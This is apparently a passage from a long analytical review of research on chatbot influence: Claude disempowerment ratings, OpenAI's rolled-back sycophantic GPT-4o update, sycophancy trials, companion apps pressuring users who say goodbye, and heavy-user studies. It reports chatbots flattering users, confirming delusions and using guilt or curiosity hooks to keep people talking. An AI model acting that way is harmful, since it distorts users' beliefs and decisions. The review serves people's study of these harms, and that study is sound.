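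The check can't rule this out. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, and fifty conversations chosen this way can't show how often the model misjudges ordinary ones. Only one person labelled them, so the study also can't show how often two people would agree on whether, for example, a value judgement is inauthentic. The researchers had set the boundaries between levels partly by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 question one of them about invented examples until the boundaries seemed clear. The ratings may therefore reproduce one team's judgement quite well but differ from the judgements others would make.

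Other errors would make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model threw out about 12% of those with moderate or severe distortion potential in the full ratings.

The checks on the actualised categories were less thorough. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the results matched their judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obviously wrong results when they searched a larger dataset for those examples. This makes a very inaccurate classifier unlikely, but a moderately inaccurate one could still have passed. If Opus wrongly found actualised reality distortion in 5% of the 7,200 conversations it judged, about half of the 720 cases would be false.

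The results for authority projection illustrate such errors. Severe cases were more than twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd for a severity scale. One of the largest groups was users who made Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the scale was meant to detect.

### What the conversations looked like

In conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, and seldom invented falsehoods. In one cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings, such as whether a colleague was secretly in love with the user. In most of these clusters, the distortion grew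 as users built on each confirmation.

Value judgment distortion mostly involved verdicts on people the user knew. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and it told users what they deserved. Action distortion typically involved complete scripts. Claude wrote romantic messages word for word for some users over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Both patterns usually stayed steady instead of escalating.

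In the actualised cases, which are more serious, some users ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had supported, and most of them kept those beliefs. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and rarely object to them. The transcripts show who asked but not why, and someone may turn to Claude for verdicts because earlier conversations taught them that it would give one. The study examined each conversation separately, so its data can't distinguish this from a habit the user already had. Anthropic also makes Claude, so it benefits from this conclusion.

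### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so there is no similar earlier sample to compare with the December one. To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. They rated 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month.

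Moderate or severe potential, amplifying factors and signs of actualised distortion all became more common, though each stayed below 10% of rated conversations. The rise was sharpest around June 2025. By November, mild potential for reality distortion had reached about 5%. Signs of actualised reality distortion peaked at about 1% in August, then partly declined. That peak is about twenty times the rate in the December sample, so rated conversations don't reliably show how common these patterns are in ordinary use.

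The timing of the increase roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, and a change in the model alone should produce a sudden jump. The six topics with the highest rates also grew as a share of rated conversations, but this doesn't explain the whole rise either, because rates went up within those topics too.

Vulnerability, which describes users rather than Claude's behaviour, increased more than any other amplifying factor. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder in a year. Users may instead have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. Any of these changes could produce the trend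 even if Claude's influence on users had not grown.

### Users' ratings and the preference model

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true for all three distortions and across topics. The ratings suggest that users did not find these conversations unpleasant. The researchers worry about this because companies use human feedback to train models.

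Some of the difference may come from timing, however. The study compares these conversations with an average over all 14 months, during which the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76% to about 84%. Conversations with disempowerment potential came disproportionately from the later months, when users approved of nearly all kinds of conversations more often. That alone could put their approval rate a few points above the average, even if users in any given month rated them no higher than other conversations.

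The same problem affects a second analysis. It found that topics such as mental health had higher rates of disempowerment potential in the months when they were more popular (a correlation of 0.92), but any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this confounding.

Approval was above average for actualised reality distortion but well below average for actualised distortion of value judgment and of action. Much of this contrast comes from how the categories are defined, so it is weak evidence that people dislike having been influenced once they notice it. A conversation usually counts as actualised reality distortion only if the user states a new conviction, often gratefully ("you've opened my eyes"), whereas the other two categories require the user to express regret or resentment. Grateful users are more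 likely to click thumbs-up than resentful ones. The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers never found a confirmed example on which to test that classifier.

They also tested whether training would reinforce the behaviour. A *preference model* scores replies by how good people would judge them to be, and developers train assistants to earn high scores. The one in this test was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

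Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as asking the AI to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to validate users and never express doubt, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these 32 times, and Opus labelled each answer as disempowering or not. In *best-of-N sampling*, the preference model picks the highest-scoring of N answers, and a larger N imitates stronger training.

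Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt are disempowering. If the scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the highest-scoring of N answers will be disempowering 30% of the time, whatever N is. If disempowering answers always score lower than the others, the top answer will be disempowering only when all N answers are, which has probability 0.3^N, or 0.8% when N is 4. If they always score higher, the probability is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% when N is 4.

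The real preference model came close to the flat line, so stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it also means training on such scores would do little to remove the behaviour. The result is limited because the prompts were artificial and chosen to be hard, and because the labels were inconsistent, which would hide a weak preference in either direction. The test also measures what training rewards, so it provides no evidence about whether any user changed.

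### Where the ratings and the influence come apart

A man who is already sure that his neighbours are watching him asks Claude whether he is right. Claude agrees, and he thanks it for confirming that he isn't crazy. The study's rules count this as actualised reality distortion, because he expresses a stronger conviction in a false belief. As with the bypass resident, Claude's influence on him depends on what he would have done otherwise, which the transcript doesn't show. The influence was zero if he would have gone to an online forum and become just as sure, but it could be large if he would have talked to a chatbot that questioned his belief.

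Users who seek confirmation and then build on it, as in this example, are the most common pattern in the study's reality distortion clusters. He may have formed the belief in conversations with Claude weeks earlier, in which case the real influence would be far greater than this transcript shows. The classifier also cannot check whether the neighbours are watching him. If they are, Claude was still wrong to be so confident, but it did not distort his view of reality. The rule is the opposite for value judgments, where a conversation does not count if Claude merely agrees with a moral opinion the user already holds.

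Good advice that a user follows exactly can also raise the rating. One of the study's examples of moderate action distortion potential is a user who asks for a reply to a work email, answers "Perfect, I'll send this", and soon asks for another. The emails may say just what the user meant, in better prose. In that case, Claude has changed what the user sends, but nobody is worse off. The figure of about 8% for relationship conversations presumably includes some people who got help with a difficult message and were right to send it.

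Such wholesale copying may also be unusual. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran for outside researchers, a Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. It also found that over half of conversations involved handing Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. These results rely on a similar automated reading of transcripts, so they share many of the same weaknesses.

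A conversation counts as actualised action distortion only if the user expresses regret in it. Suppose two people send the same message written by Claude, and one gets a friendly reply while the other gets blocked and returns to complain. Only the second case counts, although Claude influenced both people equally. People who regret a message may also never mention it, or may do so in a new chat, which the study would examine separately. Nobody has measured what fraction return to the same conversation to complain, but if it were one in twenty, the measured rate of 0.018% would correspond to a true rate of 0.36%.

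Influence on value judgments is even harder to detect. A person who has fully adopted a value from Claude has no reason to disown it, so the study's definition of an actualised case excludes the most successful influence on values. As Sharma and colleagues warn, the absence of such cases does not show that value judgments are undistorted.

### A nudge that leaves no trace

The hardest case for any study of transcripts is a model that influences everyone slightly. Suppose a chatbot always lists the arguments about a proposed bypass fairly but puts the strongest argument in favour last, and this moves each resident who asks 2 points towards yes on a scale from 0 to 100. No resident writes "you've convinced me" or regrets anything, so a classifier would rate every one of these conversations "none" for influence.

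If each of the 0.076% of conversations that the study rated as severe moved a person by 40 points, the average shift across all conversations would be 0.03 points. The invisible nudge has an average effect more than sixty times as large. It could also decide the vote. If support among the residents who asked is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes, the nudge switches 2% of them from no to yes and moves the margin among them by 4 percentage points.

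A larger sample does not help, because every transcript contains the same slant, which leaves none without it for comparison. Comparing heavy users with light users would not help either if one conversation is enough to produce the whole effect. Researchers could put the same question to the model many times and ask people on both sides whether the answers were fair. This could reveal the slant, but not whether it influenced anyone. A rating model from the same family as the chatbot might miss the slant, since a bias both models share would look neutral. In the Claude study, Opus 4.5 rated conversations that were mostly with Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family.

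An experiment can detect such a nudge because it includes people who did not receive it. Sharma and colleagues cite a writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which opinionated language models shifted the views people expressed in texts they wrote with the models' help. The DeliberationBench trial used the same kind of comparison. A beneficial nudge, such as one that left every user slightly better informed, would be just as hard to detect in the logs.

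### The case for reading transcripts anyway

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their classifiers as imperfect, say that the study should not be read as a precise measurement, and call for user interviews, studies that follow people across conversations, and randomised trials. They go too far only in suggesting that their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably a lower bound. The missing regrets make the figures too low, but false alarms make them too high, as does counting people such as the man with the neighbours, who might have believed the same thing without Claude. Because the sizes of these errors are unknown, the figures could be too high or too low overall.

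The method is more reliable for finding bad behaviour by the model. If Claude tells someone that a flickering screen proves strangers are stalking them, that is a fault whether or not the person believes it. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance chats overall but in 25% of those about relationships, so the company built training exercises from the ways users had pressed it to agree. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a test on relationship guidance. The test was demanding because it began with real conversations in which older models had already given in. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not credit the improvement to the new exercises alone.

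None of this required knowing whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Anthropic says transcripts cannot show that, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. About 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, any of which could have influenced what they did.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions associated with chatbot use. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged or helped to create. This makes it more credible that the patterns in the Claude study can accompany serious harm. But the researchers selected people who had already experienced delusions, so the logs cannot show how often similar conversations end without harm.

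The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion that involve someone who comes to serious harm could be very small or quite large. Suppose that one in 100,000 of all conversations involves such a person, and that all of these have moderate or severe potential. Because about 0.48% of all conversations have that potential, one in 480 of those would involve a person who comes to harm. If the harm were ten times as common, the figure would be one in 48. Anthropic proposes to follow up with people after Claude gives them guidance, which could narrow this range. Interviews would show what people went on to do, but estimates of the chatbot's influence would still depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without it.

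## User approval and the withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025

Companies have worrying transcripts, but they also have high ratings and frequent return visits, which seem to show that an assistant isn't harming its users. This evidence has some value because it comes from the users themselves, who know more about their own lives than any classifier does, and because it is available within days for every new version of a product. OpenAI relied on such data in April 2025 when it approved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

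### A new reward for pleasing users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers take a model that predicts text, train it on examples of ideal answers, and then apply *reinforcement learning*. In this step, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

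The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

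Changes that look harmless separately can add up. In an invented example, a model writes a frank answer and a flattering one to the same prompt, and the main signal scores the frank answer 0.20 points higher. Two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.08, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

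### The checks before launch

OpenAI put the finished candidate through its usual review, which missed the problem at every stage.

| Check | What it examined | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Excessive agreement with ordinary users was largely outside their scope |
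| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them |

OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Several candidates for the update reached A/B tests, and the winner was a version that employees called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking.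 Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The article does not name these people. OpenAI's account confirms the favourable A/B results and the testers' unease, but it does not report a rise in daily returns. OpenAI also says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

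### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Over the next two days, the company monitored early usage and feedback, while vocal users complained of absurd flattery. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

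By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

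The restored version, released in March, was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this includes the March one. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A/B tests can miss this kind of problem because they compare a new version only with the current one. If each update flatters users slightly more than the last and wins its test, the product can become much more flattering without any single test showing a large change.

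### A sound experiment with the wrong outcome

OpenAI randomised its A/B tests, so confounding was not the problem. If the four employees are right, HH caused people to come back more often. OpenAI's mistake was to treat this as evidence that the update was good for users. The extra visits were themselves a form of influence, and the only one for which the episode provides evidence.

Nobody has published a measurement of what the update did to users' beliefs, decisions or moods. The complaints show only that some people noticed the flattery and disliked it, and OpenAI's list of bad behaviours describes only what the model wrote. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. But most users had the April update for only about four days, and the article describes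 crises that developed over weeks or months. The cases also lack a comparison group. The update might still serve as a natural experiment.

The speed of the withdrawal is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that users quickly notice crude flattery. But the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that if developers train away only the sycophancy that users recognise, models may learn forms that users do not.

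### Why people like answers that mislead them

Suppose a man skips a friend's wedding to watch a football match and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. If the chatbot says he was, he gives it a thumbs-down, but he thinks about it for a few days and apologises. If it flatters him by saying a real friend would understand, he gives it a thumbs-up, doesn't apologise and gradually loses the friend.

He rated each answer within seconds, before it had any consequences. The friend, who bears some of the harm, could not rate the answers. The flattering answer also affected the rating, because a man who now believes he was right will naturally think the chatbot was right too. The more persuasive a bad answer is, the better its rating is likely to be. This may partly explain why Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion.

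Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this pattern in three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one group and as the opposite in the other (preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

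People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people in the other group, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the comparison was with a chatbot that condemned the user. Some of the 1.04 points may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that participants often read "neutral" answers as approval. Some participants may also have been right to feel more confident, since nobody can be sure who was at fault in a real quarrel.

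The other two experiments avoid this last problem. Participants imagined themselves in disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and then read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

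In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the same reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their judgement. Ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to how much a chatbot influences people, as well as to whether that influence is good.

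### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and included the neutral comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that easy agreement could do harm.

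People who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood by it than people who used the other chatbots. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster over the three weeks than the neutral group's did. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, and the gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends or family was 0.37 points smaller.

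These differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and several of their main measures showed no difference. People in the sycophantic group felt as understood by others as people in the neutral group, were as intellectually humble, and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. They also spent as much time with others. The drop in satisfaction is plausible but needs a second trial to confirm it.

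Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people who discussed conflicts. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues found large effects, perhaps partly because of their disapproving chatbot. The two teams also measured different things, and someone can become surer of being right without blaming the other person more.

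In a further experiment, 500 participants had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

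It is harder to establish whether users would reject this influence on reflection. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. Those who answered about a close friend or relative put far more weight on emotional support and reassurance than those who answered about an AI. Yet the sycophantic chatbot supplied more of both than the neutral one, so what people said they wanted from a chatbot differed from what they chose after trying one. Neither team told participants about the effects and then asked them to choose again, so the claim that users would object remains an inference.

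### Staying after saying goodbye

Time spent and messages sent can mislead even more than ratings, because people may keep talking to a chatbot they are trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges on each of six apps, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app.

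Five of the apps responded to goodbyes with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, bringing the average for all six to 31%. The pressuring replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, expressed neediness or described physically holding the user back. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real", but simulated users sent them, so the figures measure how the apps behave, not how often people encounter this behaviour. In two sets of ordinary conversations with other chatbots, users said goodbye in 23% and 12% of chats.

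The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 people in their own chat app. After 15 minutes, participants had to send a goodbye. They received one of six replies and could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. When the reply was a neutral farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that used guilt or coercion also kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, but by less.

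The hook kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies got more messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in about three-quarters of them, the person had said again that they intended to leave. A usage log would count a message like "Are you threatening me?" as engagement, just as it would count a message from a contented user.

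Retention data does not reliably reveal these tactics either. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The coercive reply scored 74 out of 100 and the needy one 70, against 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" hook, which had prolonged conversations most, scored 43, not significantly different from neutral. A company that watched for users who quit would see no reason to remove the most effective tactic. However, participants were only rating their intentions about an imaginary app, and the harm from one delayed exit is slight. The experiments show most clearly that engagement can rise sharply while enjoyment stays the same.

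A long conversation is also poor evidence that the user is well. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, reports that conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or attributed grand significance to the user. This holds whether such replies keep people talking or the most absorbed users prompt more of them.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, in a fuller account, it committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite users to try new models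 early. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

Letting testers' judgement block a launch addresses what went wrong in April. Measuring long-term satisfaction is a weaker remedy, because the model may have influenced the users who report it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot kept its lead in ratings for three weeks, so a company that averaged satisfaction over the whole period would still have chosen it. A measure that could differ from users' ratings would need to cover something outside the conversation, such as users' satisfaction with their friendships.

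The commercial reasons for pleasing users also remained. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it felt cold. The forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* quotes an OpenAI announcement that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" in response, and that it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to the company's Slack, report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

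OpenAI began to publish measurements of sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes two from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the launch. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The traffic figures are more useful because they come from real conversations and users were randomly assigned a model. But the percentages are relative, so a fall of about 70% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary, and it covers the model's answers, not their effect on users.

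Later documents are less informative about what users typically encounter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports tests for disallowed content that use examples chosen because existing models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard tests like these are good for comparing models, since easy ones stop distinguishing between them, but they cannot show how many people received a bad answer.

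### Tests that miss the product people use

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, so they usually test models through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. The chat product can add its own system prompt, memory and safety filters, and may behave quite differently.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. Research assistants graded the replies for bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good ones, such as pushing back. GPT-4o's bad behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed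 about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, which supports OpenAI's claim of improvement.

These figures are rough because there were only 14 conversations per condition and agreement between the graders was moderate. A larger problem was that the same API model changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good behaviour on these scenarios. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the good far outweighed the bad. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain some of the reversal if it had reached the API by then. An outside test can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

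A newer comparison suggests that API tests now tend to make chatbots look less sycophantic than they are in use. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots to Reddit posts about personal disputes. They measured how often a chatbot validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or told both sides of the same dispute that they were not at fault. The table gives the share of responses that showed these behaviours, averaged over the four measures.

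| Chatbot | Through the API | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The differences between the products and the API matter more than the rates themselves, because validating someone's feelings or criticising them gently can be ordinary tact. Telling both sides that they are blameless is harder to defend. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the product than through the API, while DeepSeek did it less often in the product (43% of cases) than through the API (82%). The gaps run in opposite directions, so no single correction factor would turn API results into estimates for the products. Klem and Peters used single prompts in fresh conversations and could not tell which feature of the products caused the gaps.

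The sycophancy experiments have a related limitation. Both teams gave their own instructions to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but for that comparison they tested GPT-4o through the API rather than in ChatGPT. The experiments are good evidence of how sycophantic answers affect people, but the influence on ChatGPT's users also depends on how many such answers they get, which only OpenAI can measure directly.

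## Opinion and behaviour change among heavy users

OpenAI can see how much each person uses ChatGPT, so it can compare its heaviest users with everyone else. It did this with the MIT Media Lab in 2025 and found that heavy users had more emotional conversations. In a related trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end. Treating these differences as evidence of AI influence assumes that use caused them.

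There is a fair amount of evidence on emotional state, less on behaviour outside the chat, and almost none on political and moral opinions. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real British petitions. It measured attitudes and actions separately because studies in other fields had found that the two don't always change together. For example, someone may sign a petition to be agreeable without thinking any better of its cause.

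### Heavy voice users on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages that day to a permanent group of "power users", so one day of heavy use was enough to qualify. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users, so the study has no data on people who don't use chatbots.

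In November 2024, the researchers showed both groups an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group agreed. They were also slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone had changed. It also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

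The automated labels showed a clearer difference. Power users triggered every emotional label more often than ordinary voice users, and some labels, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of them triggered a typical label in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a few people in the top tenth did so in more than half.

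The researchers followed these power users for three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered each label, then fitted a straight line to each label's daily shares. A rising line meant the person's conversations were becoming more emotional. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small minority rose.

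This is some evidence that heavy use does not steadily draw most people into emotional dependence. But people joined the group on an unusually busy day, and if that day was also unusually emotional, their later conversations would look calmer whatever effect ChatGPT had on them. The researchers did not fit the same lines for ordinary users, so they could not tell whether power users were changing differently from anyone else.

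In a separate sample of about 400,000 logged conversations, most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats, which seemed to show that talking aloud makes people more emotional.

### The 28-day trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, could test whether speaking and typing to a chatbot affect users differently because they randomly assigned participants to one or the other. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

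Participants received one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. The researchers also assigned them one of three kinds of conversation. Some could talk about anything, some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

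Participants completed questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use (1 to 5).

| Comparison | What decided who was in which group | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Chance | Voice users talked for longer. At equal usage, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent |
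| Personal prompts or free choice of topic | Chance | At equal usage, people with personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or fewer minutes a day | The participants | People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, less social and more dependent |
| End or start of the month | Nothing, since everyone went through both | On average, people became slightly less lonely and also less social |
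| ChatGPT or no chatbot | The trial had no group without a chatbot | None |

When a trial assigned people to voice or text, the large gap seen in the logs disappeared. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations, and the text version of ChatGPT triggered the labels for the assistant's own messages more often than either voice did. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. The trial may understate the effect of voice, since some participants had to discuss topics that didn't interest them and people in the voice groups could also type. Even so, a company that relied on its logs would have greatly overestimated the effect of its voice feature on users.

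The clearest causal result is that the engaging voice increased usage by about 40% over text. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Some of the increase over text may be because speaking and listening take longer than typing and reading.

#### Why adjusting for time is a problem

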